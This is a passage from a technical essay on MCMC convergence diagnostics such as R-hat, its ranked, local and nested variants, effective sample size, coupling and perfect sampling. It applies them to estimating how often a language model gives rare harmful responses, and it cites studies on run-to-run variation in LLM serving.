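Under the rule in R Documentation, R-hat is NA if any run is constant. The R package's code from 2024 instead checks all the runs together, so it returns an R-hat when one run contains failures and the other three contain none.

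ArviZ, a Python package for the same kind of analysis, has no special check for constant draws in its R-hat function, so it should divide zero by zero and return "nan" (not a number). Its effective sample size function instead returns the total number of draws when they are all the same, so a column of 4,000 zeros gets an effective sample size of 4,000. That is right for independent draws but could be badly misleading for a Markov chain that never reached the failure mode.

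### Ranks and folding

Vehtari and colleagues revised R-hat because the older version missed two kinds of disagreement. The older version compares means, so it misses runs with the same mean but different spreads. It also relies on variances, which extreme values can inflate enough to hide a real difference between runs.

Their version deals with extreme values by replacing each measurement with its rank among all draws from all runs, with ties sharing their average rank. It then converts each rank r to the point below which a fraction (r − 3/8)/(S + 1/4) of a standard normal distribution lies, where S is the total number of draws. The largest measurement therefore gets the same value whether it is slightly larger than the next one or a million times larger.

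To detect differences in spread, the method also folds the measurements, replacing each with its distance from the overall median. Suppose one run's responses have 4, 5, 5 and 6 sentences and another's have 1, 5, 5 and 9. Both means are 5, so R-hat is 0.87. The distances from the median are 1, 0, 0 and 1 in the first run and 4, 0, 0 and 4 in the second, with means of 0.5 and 2. R-hat for the distances is 1.07, even without the ranking step. The software calculates a ranked R-hat for both the original and the folded values and reports the larger.

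Vehtari and colleagues tested this on four simulated chains of 1,000 draws each, repeating every simulation 1,000 times. In one simulation, they gave one chain a third of the variance of the others. In another, they drew the chains from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite, and shifted one chain by two units. The older R-hat stayed near 1 in both cases, while the new one detected the problem. In a third simulation, with normal draws, the folded version at a threshold of 1.01 detected a chain whose standard deviation was less than three quarters of the others'. At a threshold of 1.1, it detected the chain only when its standard deviation was less than a quarter of the others'.

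These improvements would help a tester compare response lengths, but they don't change R-hat for a rare yes/no label. The label still has only two values after ranking. With ten failures in 4,000 draws, every 0 becomes about −0.003 and every 1 becomes about 3.02. This shifts and stretches the scale, which multiplies B and W by the same factor and leaves R-hat unchanged. Folding has no effect either, because the median is 0 when fewer than half the draws are failures, so each label's distance from the median is the label itself.

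A continuous harmfulness score doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the ten highest scores among 4,000 all fall in one run, which otherwise looks like the rest. After ranking, those ten draws average about 3.1 and raise the run's mean by only about 0.03 standard deviations. The mean would have to shift by about a third of a standard deviation for R-hat to pass 1.01.

### R-hat at a single cut-off

In *On the use of a local R-hat to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022) choose a cut-off x, record whether each draw is at or below it, and calculate R-hat on those yes/no values. They repeat this for every x to see where in the distribution the runs disagree, and use the largest R-hat as a summary.

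The local version of R-hat detects some differences that ranking and folding miss. In one example, three chains follow an exponential distribution and a fourth follows a uniform distribution, chosen so that all four have the same mean and the same average distance from the median. The ranked and folded R-hat stays near 1, while the local version detects the difference with 200 draws per chain.

For a failure label, however, the only useful cut-off is between 0 and 1, and there local R-hat is again the R-hat of the label. The formula from Moins and colleagues divides by M, the number of runs, where the usual one divides by M − 1, so ten failures in one of four runs give 1.0038 instead of 1.0045. Local R-hat passes 1.01 only when there are 27 failures in that run. Moins and colleagues also proved that local R-hat approaches 1 far out in the tails, whatever the runs' distributions. Almost every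 draw in every run is then on the same side of the cut-off, so the differences between runs and the variance within them both shrink towards zero. The formula squares the differences, and the squared differences shrink faster than the variance.

Their paper also offers a better threshold. If M runs agree, the effective sample size multiplied by (R-hat² − 1) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. For four runs and 4,000 independent draws, R-hat would exceed √(1 + 7.81/4,000), or about 1.001, only 5% of the time by chance. Ten failures, all in one run, would put R-hat well above that threshold. The approximation is rough for very small counts. It would flag even three failures all in one run, although the exact probability of that happening by chance is 6%.

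Moins and colleagues nevertheless recommend 1.01 as a general rule for local R-hat, because they have a smaller sample in mind. With four chains and an effective sample size of 400, local R-hat exceeds 1.01 by chance alone about 4% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% at 800. As a tester makes more draws, a fixed threshold lets through larger real differences between chains.

Lambert and Vehtari's R* method trains a classifier to guess which run each draw came from. If the classifier can't beat chance, the runs look alike. R* could suit text because a classifier can use the whole response instead of one measurement. But if one of four otherwise identical runs contains ten failures, even using them perfectly would raise the classifier's accuracy only from 25% to 25.25%.

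### Effective sample size and the tails

For Markov chains, R-hat also reflects how precisely each chain estimates the mean. If each chain has converged, the variance of its mean is the target variance divided by the chain's effective sample size. B is N times that variance, and W is close to the target variance. Substituting both into the formula gives Vats and Knudson's approximation, R-hat² ≈ 1 + M/ESS, where ESS is the total effective sample size across the M chains. A threshold of 1.01 therefore corresponds to about 50 independent draws per run.

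Splitting each run in half doubles the number of runs, M, without adding any draws. In Bob Carpenter's example, four runs with a total effective sample size of 400 have an R-hat of about 1.005 without splitting and 1.01 with it. A split R-hat below 1.01 therefore corresponds to about 100 independent draws per run.

The estimate can be erratic because B depends on only a few run means. Vats and Knudson ran five simulated chains at a time, each with a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring states, and stopped when R-hat fell below a strict threshold of about 1.0016. In 500 repetitions, the usual R-hat sometimes met this threshold almost immediately and sometimes took more than 30,000 steps. When they replaced B with an estimate based on many short batches within each chain, the number of steps varied much less.

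Even a reliable estimate would not show whether a rare failure had appeared. Four runs of 100 independent draws each are enough for a fair estimate of average response length, but about two times in three they would miss a failure mode that has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Vats and Knudson point out that the link between R-hat and effective sample size applies only to the quantity R-hat is calculated for. R-hat for length therefore indicates how precise the average length is, and a tester interested in failures would have to calculate R-hat for the failure label.

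Vehtari and colleagues proposed tail-ESS to check the less common values. It is the smaller of the effective sample sizes at the 5% and 95% quantiles, which mark off the lowest and highest 5% of draws. Tail-ESS can reveal a chain that moves well through the middle of a distribution but slowly through its edges. Burkner and Vehtari recommend a value of at least 100 per chain. But the 95% quantile is not very far out compared with rare failures. Of 4,000 draws, 200 lie above it, while a failure mode with probability 1 in 10,000 would appear less than once on average.

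### Differences between real runs

Several studies have found real differences between runs of what users took to be the same language model. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared responses from commercial services with responses from the original weights Meta released for four Llama models. Responses from 11 of the 31 services had a different distribution from those of the original weights.

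Their test compares how similar responses are within each sample and between the two samples. Its threshold is based on how much the result varies when both samples come from the same distribution. With an average of ten responses per prompt, it had a median power of about 77% against changes such as compressed weights or further training. Because one sample came from the original weights, a difference also suggested that the service had changed. But ten responses per prompt are far too few to reveal a change confined to one response in a thousand.

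A model can also change over time under the same name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave GPT-4 the same 100 sensitive questions in March and June 2023. The share it answered directly fell from 21% to 5%. If we treat each month's answers as a run of 100 independent draws, R-hat is about 1.05, which would pass the old threshold of 1.1. But an exact test of the difference gives a p-value of roughly one in a thousand.

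Sometimes runs disagree because of the servers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a routing error that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong servers, their later requests tended to go there too, so one of a tester's runs could have contained a much larger share of affected responses than the others. If the error had struck requests at random, every run would have contained about the same share, and the runs would have agreed.

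Even greedy decoding, which should always give the same text, can vary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab drew 1,000 responses to one prompt from a Qwen model at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. The responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size slightly changes the rounding in the model's calculations. When the researchers made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses were the same.

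### Finding the cause

When runs disagree, a tester should first rule out chance, especially if the runs are short. With four runs of 50 independent draws each, local R-hat exceeds 1.01 about 26% of the time even if nothing is wrong. The tester can calculate an exact p-value and then repeat the comparison with new draws, since a real difference between the machines should appear again and one due to chance usually won't.

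If the difference persists, the machines may be using different versions or settings. The tester can check this by sending the same prompt to all of them in random order over the same period, so that a change over time affects every run equally. To find out which one has changed, the tester can compare each machine with a trusted copy of the model, as Gao and colleagues did.

Different contexts can produce the same pattern even on identical machines. One machine might add a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), or one batch might use different wording. In the study by Angell and colleagues, one rewording raised Phi-4's failure probability to 19%. If one run of 1,000 samples had used that rewording and the other three had used the original request, the reworded run would have had about 190 failures. Even with such a large difference, R-hat would have been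 about 1.11, only just above the old threshold. Saving the full text that each model received makes differences in context easy to find.

Earlier turns in a conversation also cause variation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues gave models the same tasks all at once or piece by piece over several turns. When the information came in pieces, average performance fell by 39%, and the gap between a model's better and worse attempts at the same task more than doubled.

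Dependence between turns can also make identical runs look different. Suppose each run is one conversation of 1,000 turns. At each turn, the model has a 1 in 5,000 chance of starting to give harmful responses, and once it starts, it continues for ten turns on average. With four such runs, exactly one will contain failures about 40% of the time. An exact test that shuffled individual turns would then often appear to give overwhelming evidence that the runs differ. Starting a new conversation for every draw avoids this problem, as does shuffling whole conversations instead of turns.

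Which failure rate to report depends on why the runs disagree. If the ten failures in one run came from a different setting on its machine, the failure rate under that setting is about 1%, and the pooled rate of 0.25% is wrong for that machine and for the others. The other three runs had no failures in 3,000 draws, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on their failure rate.

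## How can Markov chains agree and all miss the same mode?

Markov chains can miss a mode that holds half of the probability, whereas independent draws can miss only what is rare. A chain moves in small steps and may take a very long time to move between modes. If all the chains start near the same mode, each looks stable, they agree, and R-hat is close to 1.

### A chain that seldom crosses

Suppose a model answers a question with one of four openings. "No, sorry" and "Yes, sure" each have probability 0.4995, and "No, sure" and "Yes, sorry" each have probability 0.0005. The rest of the response has the same distribution after every opening. A tester samples these responses with a Metropolis chain. At each step, the chain redraws the rest of the response and proposes to change one of the two opening words, picked at random.

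From "No, sorry", every proposal is an odd combination with about a thousandth of the current weight, so the chain accepts about one proposal in a thousand. From an odd combination, the chain is equally likely to go back or to go on to "Yes, sure", so crossing takes about 2,000 steps on average.

If the tester starts four chains at "No, sorry" and runs each for 100 steps, there is an 82% chance that none reaches "Yes, sure". In that case, R-hat for the number of words in the response will usually be below 1.01, even though the chains have missed half of the probability. The chance that 400 independent draws would all miss "Yes, sure" is about 1 in 10¹²⁰.

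R-hat for the number of words would be just as low if two of the chains had started at "Yes, sure", because the length doesn't depend on the opening. R-hat can reveal that chains are in different modes only if it is computed for a quantity that differs between those modes.

Fearnhead and colleagues demonstrate the problem by sampling from an equal mixture of two normal distributions centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. They ran chains of 1,000 steps in sets of three, with starting points drawn from a much wider normal distribution (standard deviation 5). No chain crossed between the modes. In one set, one chain settled in a different mode from the other two, and R-hat detected the problem. In another set, all three settled in the same mode, and R-hat appeared to be heading below both 1.1 and 1.01.

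The formula gives an R-hat of about 4.7 for the first set, so the outcome depends almost entirely on where the chains start. If each chain settles in the nearer mode, all three end up in the same mode a quarter of the time. The chance falls to one in eight with four chains and one in 512 with ten. So a few chains with scattered starting points are a good check for two modes that are equally easy to reach.

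### Why the draws contain no trace of the missed mode

A Metropolis chain that never proposes a move into a mode behaves exactly as it would if that mode were removed from the target distribution and the remaining probabilities were rescaled to add up to 1.

1. Rescaling multiplies the weights of all the remaining states by the same factor, so the ratio between any two of them is the same for both targets.
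2. The sampler uses the target only through these ratios. Given the same starting points and random numbers, it makes the same decisions for both targets until it proposes a state in A.
3. If it never does, the draws are identical, and so are R-hat, the effective sample size and every plot.

This resembles the comparison between an unsafe model and its safe twin, except that the chance of a clean sample is different. With n independent draws, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows if p is large. With chains, it depends on the starting points and the proposals, and can be close to 1 even if A holds 99% of the probability.

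The tester can learn slightly more from the same computation by saving rejected proposals, which MCMC software normally discards. A rejected proposal that is harmful still proves that the model can produce a harmful response, provided that the model gives it some probability.

### How much scattered starting points help

Suppose a random starting point has probability w of landing in the missed mode's basin, the region from which a chain would settle in that mode. Then K independent starting points all miss the basin with probability (1 − w)ᴷ. For w = 0.01, that probability is 96% with four starting points and still 5% with 300.

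The basin's probability w can differ greatly from the mode's probability p. Geyer (1992), in *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, gives an extreme example due to N. Polson, a distribution shaped like a witch's hat, with a broad flat brim and a narrow peak. Geyer considers a Gibbs sampler, which updates one coordinate at a time by drawing it from its distribution given the others, so it can jump from the brim to the peak only when all the other coordinates are already in line with the peak.

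If there are ten coordinates and the peak covers a tenth of the range of each, the nine coordinates not being updated all fall within the peak's range about once in a billion updates. A uniformly random starting point has a one in ten billion chance of landing on the peak. Three hundred chains of 1,000 updates each would almost certainly miss the peak and agree with each other, even if the peak were tall enough to hold half of the probability.

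For text, a natural choice is to start each chain from a response sampled from the model. Then w is the probability that a sampled response falls in the basin. If the basin contains only the failure mode, and the failure mode has probability 1 in 10,000, then 300 starting points will all miss it 97% of the time. Chains improve on ordinary sampling only if they can reach the failure mode from responses outside it.

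R-hat also becomes less sensitive to a single chain that finds a different mode as the number of chains grows. If one of M long chains is in a mode d within-chain standard deviations from the rest, R-hat is approximately √(1 + d²/M). In the mixture used by Fearnhead and colleagues, d is 8, so one such chain among 300 gives an R-hat of 1.10. If d were 2, one such chain among four would give 1.41, but one among 300 would give 1.007, which passes the strict threshold. A tester with hundreds of chains should therefore also check each chain's mean.

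### The dispute over one long run

Gelman and Rubin's proposal to run several chains from scattered starting points and Geyer's argument for running one long chain appeared in the same 1992 issue of *Statistical Science*.

Gelman and Rubin's best argument was that a single chain can look settled when it isn't. They illustrated it in a companion paper, *A Single Series from the Gibbs Sampler Provides a False Sense of Security* (1992), with the Ising model, a simple model of magnetism. They used a 100-by-100 grid in which every site is +1 or −1 and neighbouring sites tend to match, and they tracked the correlation between neighbours. In theory, this correlation is nearly 0.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.01.

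A Gibbs sampler ran for 2,000 steps from a random pattern and again from a pattern in which all neighbours matched. Each run appeared to have converged and showed no sign of still moving, but the second had settled at a higher correlation than the first. The runs differed because the sampler was very slow, even though the correlation's distribution has only one peak.

If the correlation were the only measurement, even scattered chains could agree while stuck in different parts of this model. A chain stuck among mostly positive patterns would match one stuck among mostly negative patterns, because changing the sign of every site leaves the correlation unchanged.

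Geyer accepted that disagreement shows the runs are too short, but wrote that "no comfort should be taken from the agreement of multiple runs". He thought that one run is sufficient if it is long enough, and that runs that are too short are useless however many there are. He also objected that scattering the starting points well requires knowing where the target's probability lies. Gelman and Rubin suggested first finding the modes with an optimiser started from many points, but the optimiser can miss a mode too.

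In the example with four openings, one long chain can estimate the share of "Yes, sure" better than many short ones. Suppose the tester can run 20,000 steps in total and doesn't know about "Yes, sure", so every chain starts at "No, sorry". With 200 chains of 100 steps, only about 2.5% of the draws will be "Yes, sure", although its true share is half. One chain of 20,000 steps will cross between the two openings about ten times, and its estimate will typically be within about 16 percentage points of the true share. But if the tester had started two short chains at each of the main openings, 400 steps in total would have shown the problem.

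Geyer's own paper contains a case against relying on one long run. While reanalysing Gelman and Rubin's data, he used the wrong prior (the distribution assumed before seeing the data). The resulting target had infinite total weight, so the chain had no stationary distribution to converge to. In a note added in proof, he reported that a million-step run had shown no sign of this. The chain stayed in a region that looked much like the correct answer and never reached the point near zero where the weight became infinite. A chain started close enough to zero did reveal the fault, but Geyer acknowledged that a different starting point might not have, unless someone was checking for a problem at zero.

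In a later chapter, *Introduction to MCMC*, Geyer calls this apparent convergence pseudo-convergence. The chain seems to have reached the target but has reached only the part connected to its starting point. He considers scattered chains "worse than useless" when the user knows nothing about the target except what the sampler produces, because they create unjustified confidence. He advises running the sampler at least overnight, and mentions samplers that seemed to be converging until, after weeks, they found a new region that radically changed the results.

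His chapter also points out that the theorems supporting convergence diagnostics address the wrong error. They show that a diagnostic will probably pass a chain that has converged, but not that it will probably flag one that has only pseudo-converged, which a coverage certificate would require.

Cowles and Carlin (1996), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Convergence Diagnostics*, reviewed 13 diagnostics, including Gelman and Rubin's, and compared them on two simple models. They concluded that each can fail to detect the kind of problem it was designed to detect. They still recommended running diagnostics on a small number of parallel chains, checking how strongly successive draws are correlated, and changing the sampler to make it move faster. But they emphasised that nobody can be certain that a finite sample from a chain represents the target distribution.

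Gelman looked back on the dispute in *A tale of two discussion papers* (2013) and concluded that he and Geyer had been addressing different problems. Geyer studied large, difficult problems one at a time and insisted on direct evidence that the chain was covering the whole space. Gelman wanted a routine check for people fitting many small and medium-sized models quickly. To Geyer, the Ising example showed only that 2,000 steps were far too few for a model everyone knew to be difficult. Gelman replied that he might have made that mistake himself.

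Most practitioners now follow Gelman in using several chains. Vehtari and colleagues warn that a single chain stuck in one of several modes can make the effective sample size look far too large. But Geyer's objection to relying on scattered starting points matters more to someone searching for an unknown failure mode.

### Why no diagnostic is likely to work for every chain

R-hat uses only the draws. A diagnostic could also analyse the sampler's code, but *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* (Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel, 2010) shows that even this is unlikely to be enough, in general, to tell whether a chain has converged.

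They measured convergence by variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. In their first problem, the diagnostic receives a complete description of the chain's rule, the starting state, a number of steps t, and a correct guarantee that the chain mixes by some later time t_max, whatever its starting state. It then has to distinguish between two cases:

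- By step t, the chain is within 1/4 − δ of its stationary distribution.
- At step ct, the chain is still further than 1/4 + δ from it.

The margins δ and c make the task easier because the diagnostic may give any answer for chains between the two cases. Bhatnagar and colleagues proved that the task is still at least as hard as every problem in the class statistical zero knowledge (SZK). Researchers believe that some problems in SZK can't be solved in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. The result holds whenever c is below (t_max/4t) × ln(2/(1 + 4δ)).

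For example, if δ is 0.1 and t_max is a thousand times t, c can be as large as 89. The hard task is then to distinguish a chain that is close to its stationary distribution after 1,000 steps from one that is still far from it after 89,000.

A second version concerns convergence from the worst starting state instead of a given one. This is coNP-hard, so a polynomial-time solution would prove that P = NP. For example, a short program can contain a trap that exists only if a logical formula has a solution, so finding out whether the chain can get stuck requires finding out whether the formula can be solved. A third version drops the guarantee about t_max and allows exponentially long mixing times. That problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

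These are worst-case results, so they don't show that convergence is hard to detect for any particular chain. They also rest on widely held but unproved assumptions about computation. A tester who has a proved value of t_max can still run the chain that long, but it is hard to find out whether stopping much earlier is safe.

Even a diagnostic that solved these tasks could pass a chain that misses rare failures, because a chain within 0.15 of its target can still give zero probability to a mode that should have 10%.

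### Proved mixing times and coupling

A mathematical proof can guarantee that a specific chain converges, and one common method is coupling. It compares two copies of the chain, one started at the tester's starting point and the other at an imaginary random draw from the target. The second copy therefore has the target distribution at every step. The copies use related random numbers, chosen so that they tend to meet and then stay together. They can differ after t steps only if they haven't met, so the variation distance between the first copy's distribution and the target is at most the chance that they haven't met.

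Suppose a sampler runs on a string of 100 positions, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. At each step, it picks a position at random and replaces the value there with a coin toss. Two copies that use the same positions and tosses agree at every position picked so far. The chance that some position remains unpicked after 1,000 steps is at most 100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004. After 1,600 steps, it is about 0.00001.

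A bound like this could support a coverage certificate. Suppose a tester has proved that a chain is within 0.0001 of the target after a certain number of steps from any starting point. If a failure mode has p = 0.001, each chain's final state is a failure with probability at least 0.0009. With about 3,330 independent chains, the probability that they all miss the mode is less than 5%. The calculation is almost the same as for independent draws, and it doesn't use R-hat.

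Each new target needs its own proof. Cowles and Carlin found that such proofs usually required sophisticated mathematics and laborious calculation, and that most of the resulting bounds on run length were several orders of magnitude beyond what anyone would consider feasible. One exception was a tight bound for a particular hierarchical model. Coupling also cannot make a slow chain fast. In the example with four openings, copies of the chain that start at "No, sorry" and "Yes, sure" need about 1,000 steps on average to meet, even with the best choice of random numbers.

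A tester could instead estimate the meeting time by simulating pairs of chains, but if both chains in every pair start in the same mode, they may meet quickly without ever visiting another mode.

### Perfect sampling

Perfect sampling uses a Markov chain to produce exact draws from the target distribution. Propp and Wilson published the best-known method in 1996.

1. Start a copy of the chain in every possible state at some time in the past, and run all the copies to the present with the same random numbers.
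2. If they have all merged, their common state is the draw.
3. If they haven't, start again from further in the past, reusing the same random numbers for the steps already simulated.

If a chain had been running forever, its current state would follow the target distribution. It would also have merged with the other chains, so the state they share is an exact draw from the target.

*Introduction to MCMC* calls this method the only perfect diagnostic for MCMC, since a large enough sample of exact independent draws will not miss any region with appreciable probability. But the method needs detailed knowledge of how the chain moves, because nobody can start a copy at each of 10⁵⁰ texts. In the Ising model, two copies are enough, one starting with every site positive and the other with every site negative, because all other copies stay between them. For a language model, there is no obvious ordering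 of texts that would do the same.

Geyer adds that when perfect sampling works, simply running the chain for the same computing time gives more accurate results. He therefore considers perfect sampling most useful when it fails to finish, because that shows the chain is useless for that target.

His 1992 paper also suggests starting with a related sampler known to move quickly and changing it into the real one in small steps, checking at each stage that the runs are long enough. One way is to flatten the target. If the tester replaces each weight in the four-opening example with its square root, crossing takes about 65 steps instead of 2,000. But flattening would not help much with the witch's hat. If the narrow peak held half the probability in the ten-coordinate example, taking square roots would reduce its share to about 1 in 100,000.

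### Why Stein discrepancies can miss distant modes

Stein discrepancies compare the draws with the target's formula instead of comparing runs with each other. They use the score, which is the slope of the logarithm of the target density and can be calculated without knowing the total weight. If g is a smooth, bounded function with slope g′, then the average of g × score + g′ is zero under the target. A Stein discrepancy is the largest value this average takes over the draws, for any g in a chosen family of functions. It can reveal some errors that R-hat cannot detect because all the runs share them, such as a mistake in the sampler's code.

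The test can miss a mode because the score describes the target only near the draws. In the equal mixture centred at −2 and 2, the score near 2 is almost the same as if the mode at −2 did not exist. If all the draws come from the right-hand mode, the expected average of g × score + g′ is at most about 0.0008 times the largest absolute value of g, for any choice of g. With g = 1, the random error in an average of 3,000 independent draws is about 0.04, nearly fifty times that limit.

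Fearnhead and colleagues report a different result for the simplest version, in which g is always 1. They ran three chains whose stationary distribution was the right-hand mode alone, and the average score stayed clearly away from zero. That is hard to reconcile with the densities they state, for which the average should settle at about −0.0008. In their other example, the chains sampled a normal distribution centred at 0, between the two modes. Positive and negative scores cancelled, so the average approached zero and the error went undetected. A richer family of functions prevents this cancellation but still doesn't reveal a missing mode.

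Some Stein discrepancies do come with a proven limit on the error. The proof relies on applying one step of an auxiliary Markov chain to the distribution of the draws. If each step multiplies the distance from the target by at most ρ, with ρ < 1, then the original distance is at most the change caused by one step, divided by 1 − ρ. When the auxiliary chain seldom crosses between modes, ρ is very close to 1, so the error can be large even if the change is tiny. The tester also usually doesn't know ρ. Fearnhead and colleagues give a theorem that guarantees steady progress towards the target for a standard auxiliary process, but its main condition, strong log-concavity, rules out targets with more than one mode.

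## Does nested R-hat, made for many short runs, give stronger assurance?

Nested R-hat is a better measure of convergence than ordinary R-hat for short chains, but it gives no stronger assurance that the chains have found every mode. Ordinary R-hat can stay high after the chains have converged because each chain is too short. Nested R-hat corrects this, but it requires many chains from each starting point. A given number of chains therefore covers fewer starting points, and the chains will miss any mode that none of those points leads to.

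### Why short chains look bad

Graphics processors (GPUs) can run hundreds of chains at once. When Margossian and colleagues used a GPU to sample the Rosenbrock distribution, a curved two-dimensional target, 512 chains took 3.07 seconds and four chains took 2.42. To estimate a mean with a squared error below 1% of the target's variance, four chains needed 600 to 700 steps after warmup. With 512 chains, one step was enough, because chains that no longer depend on their starting points each supply a nearly independent draw.

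R-hat was nevertheless still above 1.01 after 1,000 steps, with both four and 512 chains. It compares single chains, and the mean of a short chain is imprecise no matter how many chains are run. For converged chains whose draws are not negatively correlated, the limit of √(1 + 1/N) given earlier for independent draws becomes at least √(1 + 1/ESS₁), where ESS₁ is the effective sample size of one chain. With ten independent draws per chain, the limit is about 1.05, and adding chains doesn't lower it.

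Margossian and Gelman (2023), in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, estimated the recovery time in a flu outbreak at a British boarding school. They used four chains, each with 1,000 warmup steps, and repeated the analysis five times. When each chain then ran for another 1,000 steps, R-hat was 1.00 every time. When each ran for only ten, R-hat was 1.22, 1.08, 0.95, 1.06 and 0.98. The short runs still gave median recovery times between 1.79 and 1.86 days, against 1.85 for the long runs, a difference that doesn't matter medically. The 1.01 threshold would have rejected three of these five usable results.

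### Starting points and chance

Two chains can have different means because they started in different places or because their random moves differed. A standard identity, the law of total variance, separates these causes. The variance of a chain's mean is the sum of two parts:

- The nonstationary variance is the variance, across starting points, of the mean expected from each starting point.
- The persistent variance is the variance among chains that share a starting point, averaged over starting points.

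Warmup reduces the nonstationary variance towards zero as the chains become less dependent on their starting points. The persistent variance remains after convergence and shrinks only as the chains get longer. Checking whether the warmup was long enough requires the nonstationary variance, but ordinary R-hat doesn't separate it from the persistent variance.

Margossian and colleagues separate the persistent variance from the nonstationary variance with superchains. A superchain is a group of M chains that start at the same point but use different random numbers. Averaging over the M chains divides the persistent variance by M but leaves the nonstationary variance unchanged, because all M chains share whatever error their starting point causes. If M is large, any substantial difference between superchains must come from the starting points.

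Nested R-hat compares K superchains using two quantities:

- nB is the sample variance of the K superchain means.
- nW is the variance inside a superchain, averaged over the K superchains. Inside each one, it adds the variance between the chains' means to the average variance within the chains.

Then nested R-hat = √(1 + nB/nW).

If every superchain contains a single chain, nested R-hat is ordinary R-hat without the 1/N correction. If every chain contributes a single draw, there is no variance within chains, and nW is the sample variance of the M draws in each superchain, averaged across superchains.

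Suppose the sentence counts from the first R-hat example are now single draws from eight chains, with 3, 5, 6 and 6 from four chains that share one starting point, and 5, 8, 5 and 6 from four that share another. The superchain means are 5 and 6, so nB is 0.5. Both sample variances are 2, so nW is 2, and nested R-hat is √1.25, or about 1.12. Chance alone produces this value on average when M is 4, even though it looks high by the usual standard.

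### The threshold for one draw per chain

With one draw per chain and many superchains, the persistent variance contributes exactly 1/M to nB/nW. This holds for any sampler, and even for chains that have not converged. Anything beyond 1/M therefore comes from the starting points. Margossian and colleagues allow that part a small tolerance τ, which gives the threshold

nested R-hat ≤ √(1 + 1/M + τ)

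In their main experiments M is 128 and τ is 0.0001, so the threshold is about 1.00395. They chose τ to suit a target effective sample size of 2,000, at which the squared error of an average would be about 0.0005 of the target distribution's variance. τ is a fifth of that fraction.

This tolerance is tiny compared with the noise in the estimate. With 16 superchains, nB is typically off by about 37%, but the threshold is only 1.3% above the average value of nB/nW for converged chains. For a roughly normal measurement, converged chains would exceed the threshold about 44% of the time. Unconverged chains can also pass by chance. If the starting points caused as much variation between superchains as chance does, which is 78 times the tolerance, they would still pass about 6% of the time. Margossian and colleagues suggest recalculating the statistic at each later step and averaging the results,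 which reduces the noise.

### How scattered the starting points must be

A chain's bias is the difference between its expected mean and the target's mean. We can't measure the bias without already knowing the target's mean, so nested R-hat is useful only if agreement between superchains implies a small bias. Margossian and colleagues call a sampling process (δ, δ′)-reliable if, whenever nB/nW is at most δ, the squared bias is at most δ′ times the target's variance. The definition uses the values of nB and nW for infinitely many superchains, so it ignores the noise from using a finite number.

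They then work out when reliability holds for a normal target with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The starting points also follow a normal distribution, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. In place of a real sampler they use a Langevin diffusion, a continuous process in which a point drifts towards the target's centre while random noise pushes it around. After time T, with one draw per chain:

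- squared bias = (μ₀ − μ)² × e^(−2T)
- nB/nW = 1/M + σ₀²/(σ²(e^(2T) − 1))

Both the squared bias and the starting-point part of nB/nW eventually shrink in proportion to e^(−2T), so one can serve as a clock for the other. But if the starting points are too close together, their influence on nB/nW becomes negligible while the bias is still large. When the initial squared bias is above the tolerance, the process is reliable if and only if

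σ₀² > (δ − 1/M) × ((μ − μ₀)²/(δ′σ²) − 1) × σ²

With the threshold above, δ − 1/M equals τ. If δ′ is also set to τ, the condition is roughly that σ₀, the spread of the starting points, must be at least as large as the distance between their centre, μ₀, and the target's centre, μ.

For example, suppose the target has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the starting points have mean 10 and standard deviation 1. When the starting-point part of nB/nW has fallen to 0.0001, the squared bias is still 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance. The average of 2,048 chains is then wrong by 0.1, more than four times its standard error, even though the superchains agree. If the starting points had a standard deviation of 10 instead, the squared bias would be about 0.0001 when the starting-point part reached 0.0001.

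The theorem covers a target with one peak. Margossian and colleagues also ran a numerical test on a mixture of two normal distributions, with 1,024 superchains of 16 chains each. Nested R-hat was reliable in this test even when the starting points were less scattered than the formula requires, because with 1,024 of them, some usually landed near each peak. They argue that when R-hat fails on targets with several peaks, the cause is often too few starting points rather than too little spread.

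### Six targets and 2,048 chains

The main experiments used 2,048 chains in 16 superchains of 128. Five of the six targets came from ordinary statistical work or standard tests of samplers: the Rosenbrock distribution, a model of exam coaching in eight schools, a credit-risk model, a pharmacokinetic model, and a 501-parameter model of 400 students answering 100 questions. The sixth was an artificial mixture of two well-separated normal distributions in 100 dimensions, with weights of 30% and 70%.

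Margossian and colleagues varied the warmup from 10 to 1,000 steps, then took one draw from each chain. They compared nested R-hat with the actual squared error, which they could calculate because they knew the right answers from theory or much longer runs. They repeated this ten times for each target.

After short warmups, both nested R-hat and the error were large. Results below the threshold were judged against the error that converged chains would exceed only 5% of the time. On the five ordinary targets, the share of these results with a larger error approached 5%, though it was sometimes higher. So when nested R-hat was low, the chains had usually converged.

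On the mixture, each chain stayed in the mode where it settled, even after 1,000 steps. Nested R-hat and the error were both large in every recorded result. The diagnostic correctly flagged the problem because the superchains had reached both modes. If each mode attracts half of the starting points, all 16 superchains settle in the same one about once in 33,000 attempts. But if one mode attracts 5% of them, all 16 miss it 44% of the time. With 2,048 separate starting points, about 100 chains would have settled in that mode.

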